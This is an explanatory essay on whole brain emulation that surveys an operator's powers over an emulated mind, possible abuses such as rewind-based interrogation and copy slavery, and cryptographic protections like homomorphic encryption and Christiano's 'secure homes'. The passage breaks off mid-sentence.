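# Whether an emulated mind can be protected from the people who run it

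## What an emulated mind is and what its operator can do to it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain into software so closely that the software works the way the brain did. The result would be an emulated mind, a person or animal whose thinking happens on a computer. Writers also call such minds uploads, ems, sims or digital people. None exists yet. Whoever controlled the hardware running an emulated mind (the operator) could do things to that mind that no ruler, owner or doctor has ever been able to do to a human being. Since at least 1993, people have asked whether such a mind could have any protection beyond the operator's good will.

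### Scan, model, run

The usual description of brain emulation comes from Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes at length. Researchers would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, its internal causal structure will be essentially the same as the original brain's.

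Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many points. If a person were emulated this way, no biological original would remain to check on the emulation or complain on its behalf.

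A connectome is a wiring diagram. It doesn't record the true strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical character of each neuron, so modellers have to supply them. The simplest common model treats each neuron as a leaky container of charge: input raises its voltage, the voltage drains back towards a resting level, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires and resets. Let *A_ij* be the number of synapses (contact points) from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits. Each time *j* fires, it sends *i* an input of strength *w* × *A_ij*, where *w* is one constant for the whole brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a fly model this way in 2024. They found *w* by trial and error and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

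Running the model means calculating its next state from its present one, in small steps of simulated time. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that simulation software also has interfaces for reading out the state of the system and for feeding it stimuli. Developers include these because without them the emulated mind would be blind and deaf, and its makers could not tell whether it worked. But the two interfaces, along with the file of numbers that stores the model, also give the operator most of their power over the emulated mind.

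"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model may imitate the author's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it could not.

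### How far the field has come

The newest large connectome, which a consortium published on 3 September 2026, maps a male fruit fly's brain and the nerve cord that runs from it to the body. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work. A map of a female fly's brain came out in 2024. The team plans to map larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, a tiny fish, next, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

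The boldest claims also concern flies. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fly, and showed a virtual one walking, grooming and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had used the brain model from Shiu's 2024 paper and had not released the novel part, the link between brain and body. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука (2026), in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), explained that only the wiring and the number of contacts in Shiu's model came from the map. Another model predicted the remaining properties, or the modellers set them to one value for the entire brain. Even with these simplifications, when the modellers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's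 proboscis. When experimenters used living flies to test the model, activating the cells it had identified, some of its predictions held and others failed.

That is a respectable scientific model, but it is far from a fly in a computer. After the male connectome came out, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault went through the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the best-known one conceded that it had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly "saw". Other projects had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program produced the behavior.

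Emulations of larger brains are further off. Researchers have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains down to the synapse, but they were still correcting the reconstructions in 2025, and their working models cover only particular circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady. The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest dense reconstruction from it is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count just 104 fully checked neurons in it. Besides the gaps in wiring, nobody has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal, including the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose roughly 300 neurons biologists first mapped in 1986.

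A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the fly map. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running an emulation of one would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 calculations a second. If that is anywhere near right, the first human emulations would run in data centres, on machines they would be unlikely to own.

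*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the field report, says emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars. Maximilian Schons, who coordinated the report, expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades" in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He used to think the idea absurd, but changed his mind as mapping a mouse's connectome came to look more feasible. A 2023 estimate put that work at up to 17 years and at least $7 billion, mostly for human proofreading, and he now sees a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives "a few decades", but an Allen scientist helped write the field report, so this estimate is hardly independent. Shiu, another contributor to the report, holds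 equity in Eon. Cheaper mapping is real progress, but it doesn't settle which biological details a faithful model needs, which the field report lists among its open problems.

### Would anyone be there?

An emulated mind needs protecting for its own sake only if it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that mind. The question of how to protect one therefore assumes that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. The argument for taking this assumption seriously is that brains produce consciousness, brain cells are physical systems, mathematics can describe physical systems as precisely as one likes, and computers can work through the mathematics. Chomanski, who takes this argument from a 2013 paper by Tyler Bancroft, treats it as enough to justify asking the ethical questions now. Linssen and Koene adopt the feasibility of emulation as an axiom.

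Many people reject the assumption. Eric Mandelbaum, whose 2022 critique Chomanski summarises, doubts that consciousness is a matter of functional organisation, meaning how the parts affect one another regardless of what they are made of. It may depend instead on the particular way neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical form. On a mild reading, the copy would have to reproduce detail below the level of the neuron, which current proposals do not plan for. A strict defender of a biological basis for consciousness would say that no amount of detail helps, because a computed brain feels nothing, just as a computed stomach digests nothing. If so, deleting an emulated mind only destroys a file. The file might still contain the secrets of a dead person and everyone they knew, but nobody inside it would suffer from its misuse. No current experiment can decide between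 these views. The rest of the discussion grants the assumption for the sake of argument.

### The operator's powers

An operator has eight powers over an emulated mind that matter here. Most of them go beyond controlling who is held, where and for how long, so comparing the operator to a jailer or a surgeon is useful mainly for showing where the comparison fails.

| Power | What the operator does | The nearest a jailer or surgeon comes |
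|---|---|---|
| Reading the state | Extracts the value of every variable in the model, whether or not anyone can yet interpret them as thoughts | A jailer can search a cell and interrogate; a surgeon can record from a small patch of brain |
| Copying | Starts another run from a snapshot, a stored record of the mind's complete state at one moment | Neither can turn one prisoner or patient into two |
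| Pausing | Stops the calculation and resumes it later, with no gap that the mind could feel | A surgeon can anaesthetise a patient, whose body goes on ageing |
| Rewinding | Runs the mind again from an earlier snapshot, so that it has no memory of what followed | Some drugs block new memories for a while; none returns a brain to last Tuesday |
| Editing | Changes numbers in the model, and with them memories, moods or aims | A surgeon can cut or stimulate tissue, crudely and at some risk; a jailer can persuade or frighten |
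| Controlling the senses | Supplies everything the mind sees, hears and feels, including its own body | A jailer can blindfold a prisoner or lie to her, but she still feels the floor |
| Setting the speed | Makes the mind's time pass faster or slower than the clock | A jailer cannot fit a century of solitary confinement into a weekend |
| Deleting | Erases the running mind and its snapshots | Both can kill, and both leave a body |

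In the passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg observes that anybody with access to the system could erase or change the mind, and that some violations, such as illicit copying, would be undetectable. An intruder or a night-shift administrator could therefore do any of this just as the machine's legal owner could. Sandberg also notes that the mind's body is not self-contained. Unlike a prisoner, who would be hungry but perhaps free if the guards walked away, an emulated mind abandoned by its operator stops when the machine does.

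An operator can also combine these powers. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company in 2080 that emulates a human brain, names the result Emma, and sets out to make her safe and productive. Emma starts as a composite of thousands of scans, so she isn't a continuation of any one person. The staff fake her escape into the real world to see what she will do. When she chooses badly, they erase the memory, adjust her parameters and try again. They learn that she does clerical work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a good holiday, so they keep returning her to that state. They also create short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem and report back. One stage of this process takes ten million years of Emma's experience but a little under two calendar years.

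The company in the story follows safety rules, and some of its employees sincerely hope to end wage labour. Nobody in the story is a sadist. Bradley and Saad offer it as a stylised case, not a forecast, but it shows how ordinary commercial and safety motives could lead a company to use nearly all the powers listed, while Emma remembers very little of it.

### A question from 1993

On 1 June 1993 Steve Witham posted a short message, *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, to two mailing lists. One was for extropians, who looked forward to life extension and machine intelligence, and the other was for cypherpunks, who wanted strong cryptography in private hands. Witham asked how a process running in a computer could ever verify that it had privacy, and how a person about to be uploaded could arrange for it in advance (Witham, 1993).

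He assumed strong public-key cryptography, computers that truly resist tampering, and operating systems with proven isolation between processes. He even assumed that people might memorise things that no one could decode from a dump of their upload's memory. He then asked whether you could stop "the bad guys" from copying you and torturing the information out of the copy, and whether you could be secure even if they did. Even with these generous assumptions, he found the question tough.

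Even if the tamper-proof computer exists, the mind still has to find out that it is running on one, and everything it knows about its surroundings comes through inputs that an operator could be forging. Emma, too, had excellent evidence that she had escaped. Witham's message therefore contains two problems, keeping the operator out and knowing that the operator is out, and solving the first does not automatically solve the second.

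Sandberg's 2014 paper brought the subject from mailing lists into academic ethics and extended it to animals, which would probably be emulated first and whose moral status he considered uncertain. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, returned to Witham's first problem and proposed using encryption to hide the mind from the hardware running it.

### Measuring vulnerability

A list of powers says what could happen to an emulated mind. To compare protections one also needs some measure of how exposed the mind remains once a protection is in place, and Chomanski adapts one from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. On Vrousalis's definition, B is vulnerable to A when three things are true together:

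1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A has the discretion to withhold it.

As it stands this is all or nothing. Chomanski calls the full case extreme vulnerability and lets each condition vary. B is less vulnerable if the thing is merely helpful and not essential, if several independent suppliers could provide it, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. (Suppliers need not always be independent. Rivals can be better still, if one's refusal makes another likelier to step in.)

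An unprotected emulated mind does badly on all three counts. It needs computing power at every moment, it can get that only from whoever holds its state, and by default nothing obliges the holder to keep providing it. Chomanski compares its position to a small child's, except that the mind may have an adult's abilities and the dependence may never end. Adults also trust other people with their lives, as when they board a plane, but they choose to, and their dependence ends when the flight does.

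The measure needs some care when applied to privacy. A mind that wants to keep running needs only one willing host (a company or person that supplies it with computing), so each additional independent host makes it safer. But preventing copies requires restraint from every host that holds a readable snapshot, so each additional host increases the risk that a dishonest one will copy the mind.

The third condition is the host's discretion, and limiting it helps the mind only when the limits bind the host to the mind's interests. A host acting under a government's order has less discretion, but the mind may be no better off. A bankrupt host has no computing left to give, so it is not choosing to withhold anything. Vrousalis uses a separate term, absolute vulnerability, for exposure to harm that does not depend on another agent's contribution, and insolvency is closer to this, as are fires and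 power cuts. The mind stops whether the host withholds computing or runs out of it, so a scheme that defeats every malicious operator still leaves the mind exposed if it makes no provision for unpaid electricity bills.

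## How copying, pausing and editing become abuse

An abuser usually wants to keep an emulated mind running, unlike an insolvent host, which harms the mind by ceasing to run it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, mentions the fear that your mind will run on a system controlled by someone who does not have your interests at heart. People who believe the emulation would really be them may fear this more, and they are presumably also the most likely to volunteer for emulation.

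### Asking the same question 5,000 times

A human prisoner learns from each of an interrogator's failed approaches, so a bluff rarely works twice. An operator who holds a snapshot of an emulated mind can rewind it after each failure and start again with a mind that remembers none of the earlier attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

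1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each approach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an operator who makes 5,000 fresh attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, since the probability that they all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The operator has better than even odds by the 693rd attempt. Someone questioning a biological prisoner, with time for twenty approaches at the same odds, would succeed about 2% of the time, without accounting for the prisoner's growing wariness.

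If the operator lets the successful run continue, the mind remembers a single conversation, in which it gave way the first time anyone asked. If each attempt lasted an hour, the failed ones could add up to nearly seven months of interrogation that the mind doesn't remember. The operator could fit them all into one hour by running 5,000 copies at once.

The calculation makes some assumptions that may not hold. A model restarted from the same snapshot, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, will do the same thing again. The operator therefore has to vary his approach, and *p* is the share of approaches that would work on this mind at that moment. It could be zero, since some people would never betray a friend and others don't know the secret. If there is a 10% chance that *p* is zero, the operator's chance of success can't exceed 90%, however many times he tries. But the formula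 assumes that he guesses blindly, when in practice he would notice which openings made the mind hesitate and build on those. For most people, I expect this learning to raise his chance of success more than the possibility that *p* is zero lowers it.

A mind that is made to talk may not tell the truth. An operator can test a password at once, but a name or a hiding place is harder to check. If the operator ran the mind several times, telling it a different lie at the start of each run, matching answers would be better evidence than one prisoner's word. Someone who only wants a confession to show a court doesn't need that check, and could probably get a confession from almost anybody. The same method would work for a signature on a contract or a change to a will. Technical barriers to rewinding, if they held, would prevent the operator from starting afresh after each failed attempt.

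### A five-year weekend

An emulated mind running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about five and a half years in a 48-hour weekend. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulated minds, treats this as the typical working speed. He expects the cost of running a mind to be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range of at least a million times above and below the human rate. If so, putting a mind through five and a half years of solitary confinement in a weekend takes about the same amount of computing as doing it at human speed. The weekend version needs a thousand times the hardware for a thousandth of the time, and it leaves others little time to intervene. If a thief takes a mind on Friday evening, the mind could spend years in confinement before a court sits on Monday morning.

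Slowing a mind down harms it in a less obvious way. At a thousandth of normal speed, an eight-hour day inside lasts eleven months outside, so after a few weeks of work the mind could have lost everyone it knew. Pausing has the same effect without any time passing for the mind. An operator could stop a mind for thirty years and resume it among strangers, after the witnesses to any abuse had died and the time limits for bringing a case had run out.

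Whether a sped-up mind's experience counts for its full felt length is disputed. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen asks whether the length of a good or bad experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it feels, and mentions digital persons as beings for whom the two might differ greatly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the question as open. The case for counting felt time seems clearer for a sped-up emulation than for a dull meeting that feels endless, because the emulation really has all the thoughts and bad nights of five and a half years. If suffering were measured only by the clock, moving a tormented mind to a computer a thousand times slower would make its torment a thousand times worse, even with every calculation unchanged, which is hard to accept.

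How many people could afford to do any of this depends on whether computing power, scanning or neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew 100,000 random scenarios for when each would arrive. In the 56% where computing power came last, a million dollars bought at most one human-speed emulation. Where scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had kept improving in the meantime, and in some scenarios the same money bought billions of emulations, or fewer but faster ones, up to the hardware's speed limit. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If a breakthrough in neuroscience came late, an ordinary criminal might be able to afford a thousand copies as soon as emulation became possible.

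### How many victims?

An operator who runs a thousand copies of one mind in a thousand different rooms has a thousand victims, because each copy has different experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether copies also count as separate victims when they run in step with identical states and inputs. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they share one.

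Bostrom argues partly on ethical grounds for Duplication, the view that copying a brain in severe pain adds more pain. Under the rival view, Unification, an exact copy adds none, so pain would be no reason to object to making it. Torturing a person would also be no worse than doing nothing if an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. The universe may well be infinite, and chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true in such a universe, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because the experience would exist anyway. Bostrom thinks we should reject Unification rather than accept this.

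In a mailing-list reply to the paper, Bruno (2008) called the infinite-universe argument "wishful thinking". He has a point, because ethics might simply be in trouble. Bostrom's argument from evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1, but a reading of 2.7 is still evidence because far more observers will get it. Unification counts each distinct experience once, however many brains have it, so the misled observers would be as numerous as the others and measurements would no longer be evidence.

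Bostrom also tries to say when one mind becomes two. In his example, a mind runs on a computer made of copper wires. Engineers slice every wire lengthwise, insulate the two halves from each other, and then carry them apart. He places the doubling at the insulation step, because from then on each half would respond independently if given different inputs. Doubling each small component and rejoining the outputs creates no second mind. For cases in between, with unreliable parts or partial separation, *Quantity of experience* allows for a fractional number of experiences. On this view, an operator who mirrors a mind on an independent second machine to guard against hardware faults would double whatever the mind was suffering.

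The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a story about two identical brains that swap their matter piece by piece until each lies where the other was. Since you never seem to move, he concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, however we describe the swap. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the states of observers, rejects simple counting. On its account, starting a simulation does not create an observer and shutting it down does not kill one. That would remove much of the usual worry about deletion, but only for someone who accepts a very unusual foundation for physics.

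The dispute does little to excuse an abuser. Unification applies only while the copies have identical experiences, and their experiences diverge as soon as one of them hears a different word. The interrogator's 5,000 attempts all differ because their purpose was to try different approaches.

### Consent after an edit

Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulation arrives, so people will be able to make only a limited set of useful changes to emulated minds. If so, an operator couldn't just delete one belief. But an operator who can rewind the mind has less need to understand it. They can change some numbers, watch what the mind does, restore the snapshot and try others, as the staff do with Emma in Bradley and Saad's story. By trial and error, they might find a change that weakens resistance, erases the memory of some harm or removes the wish to complain.

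After an edit, the mind may sincerely say that it is content. When a patient objects to treatment but is later grateful for it, we normally give her gratitude some weight because we assume her judgement is sound after the treatment. But an edit may have been designed to change the mind's judgement, in which case its gratitude is not evidence that the edit was justified.

An operator can manufacture consent without altering the mind or the recording. He runs the mind 5,000 times, asks for consent in a different way each time, and keeps a run in which it agrees. If one way of asking in 1,000 gets a yes, he will almost certainly get a recording of the mind agreeing. A record of consent therefore proves little to anyone who doesn't know how often the operator asked. The mind's testimony that all is well is weak evidence for the same reason.

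Consent given honestly beforehand raises a different problem, because the person who gives it may never learn what she agreed to. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg is interested in whether an emulated person may volunteer for very painful or even lethal experiments if the operator will delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. He leaves the question open but notes that current views on self-experimentation would forbid it. A human subject who finds the first session unbearable can refuse a second, but the restored volunteer doesn't remember the first and may well agree again for the same reasons as before. Only the copy undergoing the experiment knows enough to refuse, and she is the one the operator will delete under the agreement.

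### Slavery without a whip

qntm's short story "Lena" shows what all this might look like as office routine. It is fiction, written as a dry encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan that anyone could run. The man who gave the scan, Miguel Acevedo, was an enthusiast for the research, so copies of him wake up cheerful and willing. In the story American courts rule that he has no right to control its use, and the file spreads around the world. Users have found by experiment that his copies cooperate best when told that the year is 2033, so that is what they tell them. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, points to the story when he describes the fear that someone could obtain a person's code and run "tons of copies in horrible conditions". As fiction it is no evidence of what courts or companies would do, but every technique in it follows from powers that an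 unrestricted operator would have.

In "Lena" the motive is unpaid labour, and economists have argued about how far it would go. In Hanson's scenario, anyone with spare hardware can copy a good worker, so competition drives wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most workers are temporary copies that end after a short task. Hanson still expects most of these lives to be tolerable, because emulated workers need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, and they spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings. He also thinks they would see the end of a short-lived copy less as a death than as something they choose not to remember, though that view depends on their having had a choice.

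Hanson thinks low wages also remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner who takes a worker's wages still has to pay for the hardware. If that costs $1 an hour and a free worker earns $1.10, the owner makes ten cents an hour, before paying for any guards. But the argument weakens quickly as wages rise. At the top of Hanson's range, a free worker earns $4 an hour and an owner would keep $3.

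Hanson adds a historical argument in *The Future of Slavery*. Slave owners relied on pain mostly for simple, hated work such as rowing galleys, mining or picking cotton. Where the work needed care or initiative they tended to leave slaves more discretion, punish them less and let them keep some earnings, because motivation and the risk of sabotage mattered more. Most jobs in his emulated economy are complex. And since the earliest scans destroy the brain, the first people scanned would be well-paid volunteers who expected decent treatment, in a society that forbids slavery. He observes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. (For the South this is far too low. The 1860 census counted nearly a third of the people in the slave states as slaves.)

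Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, disagrees. In his reply at Econlib (2016), he objects that research on motivating workers studies people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists did complex work quickly in fear of their lives, because they could not leave. Threats often backfired on slave owners who couldn't tell what each slave was capable of and so punished people for missing impossible targets. With copies of a few well-known originals, an owner would know almost exactly what to demand. Caplan expects a large majority of emulated minds to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He starts from the premise that most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard them as human. Hanson answers in *Caplan Debate Status* that either the first people scanned regard emulations as human and expect good treatment, or somebody has killed them against their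 will.

The Soviet example shows that terror can work on clever people, but not that it works best. Hanson can fairly ask why a competitive firm would choose it. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* he suggests that if ruling groups tend to be harsher than efficiency requires, more competition should mean fewer slave-like lives. But both men treat fear and reward as the main ways to get work out of someone, and an operator has others. Emma, who is always just back from her holiday, works without being threatened and experiences nothing that Hanson would call intolerable. Even if his forecast about pain is right, the economy could still consist largely of people who have no say in anything.

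Hanson thinks that full-control slavery would probably be profitable in some jobs if the law allowed it. He adds that the number of willing or captured workers hardly matters, because copies of a single productive slave "could fill a whole slave sector". Failing to protect one person could therefore lead to a whole sector of enslaved copies.

### Motives that wages do not touch

The other reasons to abuse an emulated mind have little to do with market wages. A spy who wants a trade secret needs the mind only for an afternoon and doesn't care about its morale. Researchers have a more respectable motive, because copies of one mind, started from the same snapshot with one condition changed, would make better experimental controls than twins. In the Live Science article, Sandberg advises assuming that an emulated animal can suffer as a real one does. He recommends giving it virtual painkillers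 or leaving the pain system out of the model, but a laboratory that studies pain can't do either.

Hanson's argument is weakest against cruelty for its own sake, because a sadist isn't trying to make money. Injury, death and the difficulty of hiding a body limit what he can do to a biological victim. But the operator of an emulated mind can restore the victim after each session, and the abuse may leave no sign outside the machine. If people could one day run emulated minds on home computers, such abuse would be about as hard to police as illegal images are now.

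Copying also changes hostage-taking. An ordinary kidnapper has one hostage and must eventually either give her back or lose his bargaining power. A kidnapper with a snapshot can hurt or delete one copy to show that he is serious and still have another to bargain with. He can also return her and keep a copy. Relatives who pay can't know whether he has deleted the rest, so the ransom buys them very little and he can demand another next year. If everyone understood this, families might refuse to pay and kidnapping might stop being worthwhile, though refusing seems a lot to ask of a parent who can hear their child's voice.

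### Thieves

Someone who steals a snapshot of an emulated mind and runs it elsewhere also becomes its operator but, unlike a legitimate one, has no licence, reputation or contract to lose. Hanson expects most emulated minds to fear such theft because it could lead to torture, slavery and the exposure of their secrets.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risks of brain emulation seem closely tied to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can in practice keep control of their processors' time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. They lean tentatively towards making emulation software open to everyone, which they think makes emulation safer if the computers running it can be secured, but perhaps more dangerous if insecurity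 is deep and unavoidable.

Their measure works well for geopolitics, but it is too optimistic about the individual mind, because having a snapshot could still be dangerous even if processor theft were rare and brief. A company can find an intruder who has hijacked its processors, shut him out and recover its machines, but nobody can take back a stolen snapshot. The original keeps running, so its owner may never learn of the theft, and one successful theft in twenty years is enough to put the mind at risk.

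An emulation's size gives it some protection at first. If the state of a human emulation fills 1 to 3 petabytes, as the field report's memory estimate suggests, a thief with a connection of ten gigabits a second would need between nine days and a month to copy it, and a competent defender might notice that much data leaving. An insider could avoid the connection by carrying out a case of disks. To run the mind at normal speed, the thief would also need a large data centre or many machines stolen from other people, which is where Eckersley and Sandberg's concern about processor time applies. But copying and running the mind both get easier as hardware gets cheaper, and a thief can store a snapshot until running it becomes practical.

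*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, a newsletter essay, notes that attackers have broken many implementations of secure hardware and that the field has yet to settle on a standard approach. Its author thinks that openly designed chips from several manufacturers, with inspection and physical shielding, might deter all but the most dedicated attackers. The essay also calls for methods that use a small amount of secure hardware to protect a large amount of computation, which an emulated mind would need. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* proposes encryption, a device for locating a stolen copy and a function that makes the copy erase itself. The erase function would do nothing while the copy sat in storage, since a stored mind executes no instructions, and a thief who could read the file could remove the function before starting the mind. Encryption would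 have to stop the thief from reading the file, but ordinary encryption protects a mind only until someone decrypts it to run it.

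## Encryption that hides the mind from its operator

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting them, so in principle a host could run an emulated mind that it could not read. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, but nobody knew how to do it securely for every kind of calculation until Craig Gentry found a method in 2009. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* he compares it to a jeweller who doesn't trust her staff. She locks gold and diamonds in a box with gloves built into its wall. The staff can assemble a ring through the gloves, but only she has the key to take it out. (Her box is transparent. In the mathematical version the workers can't see what they are making either.)

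### A scheme small enough to do by hand

Gentry illustrates the method with a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, pick a small random number *m′* that is even if the bit is 0 and odd if it is 1, and add a random multiple of the key:

*c* = *m′* + *pq*

To decrypt *c*, find how far it lies from the nearest multiple of *p* and check whether that distance is odd or even.

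If the key is 101, the key holder can encrypt a 1 by adding a small odd number, 3, to a multiple of the key, 47 × 101, which gives 4,750. To encrypt a 0, the key holder adds a small even number, 2, to 58 × 101, which gives 5,860. A host that sees these two numbers can't tell which hides the 1, since both are even, but it can still add them to get 10,610. The key holder divides this by 101 and finds a remainder of 5, which is odd, so the answer is 1, the sum of 1 and 0. If the host multiplies the two numbers instead, it gets 27,835,000. The remainder is then 6, which is even, so the answer is 0, the product of 1 and 0. The host has done both calculations correctly without learning what it was adding or multiplying.

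Multiplying two bits is the logical operation AND, and subtracting a bit from 1 is NOT. Any program, including one that simulates neurons, reduces to a long enough sequence of these steps.

The small numbers 3 and 2 are the noise. Without noise, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, and anyone with a few of them could work out the key as their common divisor. But noise grows as the host calculates. If the host multiplies four copies of 4,750 together, the noise becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The nearest multiple of 101 is now 20 above the result, and 20 is even, so decryption gives 0 instead of the correct 1. A real key runs to thousands of digits and tolerates more noise, but a brain emulation requires so many calculations that the noise would exceed any fixed limit.

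Gentry's remedy, bootstrapping, is to give the host an encrypted copy of the key. The host runs the decryption procedure on the noisy data while everything, including the key, stays encrypted. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with less noise. In the jeweller analogy, the gloves stiffen after a minute's work, so the worker puts the box inside a new one that already contains the old box's key, opens the old box through the new gloves and carries on.

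Cryptographers judge such a scheme by a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it is. The scheme is secure if no feasible amount of computing lets him do noticeably better than a coin toss. An operator could therefore pick two complete mental states, one blissful and one in agony, and be unable to tell which his machine was running. *Homomorphic encryption* (Gentry, 2022) explains that this guarantee is conditional. Cryptographers prove that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem that they believe, but have not proved, to be hard.

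### Someone has to hold the key

Someone who sends out encrypted data for processing normally gets the result back and decrypts it herself. A person whose brain was destroyed in scanning can't do this, because she exists only inside the encrypted computation. If she leaves the key with a friend, the friend can decrypt her whole state as well as her words, and could run a readable copy of her. If she has the key destroyed, she may go on thinking, but nobody outside can read anything she says. Keeping the key in her own encrypted memory doesn't help, because whatever she decrypts with it comes out encrypted again.

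Homomorphic encryption doesn't stop the operator from editing her either, because the property that lets him calculate on her state also lets him tamper with it. If he adds 1 to 4,750, he gets 4,751, which decrypts to 0, so he has flipped a bit that he couldn't read. In the versions where anyone may encrypt data, he could also swap in values he chose. He would know where to put them because he runs the program and can see which encrypted number feeds which step. For example, he could send her a pain signal, though he would never see her response.

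The mind needs a program that holds the key, uses it only in ways the mind has approved, and keeps it secret even while running on the operator's machine. Obfuscation aims to produce such a program.

The relevant kind is indistinguishability obfuscation, which takes a program and returns a scrambled one that behaves identically. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, as with one that computes 2(a + b) and another that computes 2a + 2b, nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The scrambled program therefore can't reveal more than the scrambled form of *any* equivalent program of that size, including the one that hides its secrets best. Cryptographers can't promise more than this for every program, because some programs reveal their secrets however they are written.

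### The secure home

*Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano's 2021 proposal, combines these tools in three steps.

He begins by writing a virtual home. Its occupant controls every detail, decides how to hear messages from outside, and can visit worlds that other people run and return from them quickly. Nobody else can directly alter the occupant's mind or simulated body. The occupant can pause for as long as they like, and has private storage and computers for checking signatures or holding encrypted conversations. All this would add little to the memory and computing that the emulation needs. A terabyte of memory for the home is a thousandth of the field report's lowest estimate for a human emulation, and a trillion operations a second is a ten-millionth of its estimate for computing.

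The next step is to combine the mind and its home into one program and obfuscate the whole program. If Christiano obfuscated only the mind, the operator would still supply everything the mind saw and felt. When the home is obfuscated too, the operator's signals reach the home first, and it handles them according to the occupant's rules.

Finally he distributes the obfuscated program and "hopefully" destroys all unprotected copies. This last step is a serious problem, because a mind exists in readable form before anyone can obfuscate it. Many people would handle the scan, and someone would have to run the obfuscation program on it. No mathematical proof can show that a company has deleted an ordinary file. If the company keeps one backup, it has as much power over that copy as it would have had without the scheme.

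A dishonest company could run the backup inside a replica of the promised home and fake the result of any test the backup tried, so the backup might not know it was being deceived. The secure home therefore doesn't solve Witham's second problem, which is how a mind can know that the operator is locked out.

### What the controller does at each step

Obfuscation works on a circuit, a fixed calculation that takes an input, gives an output and stops. A mind has to keep going. Write *S*[*t*] for the state of the mind and home at step *t*, and *C* for the circuit that advances them by one step:

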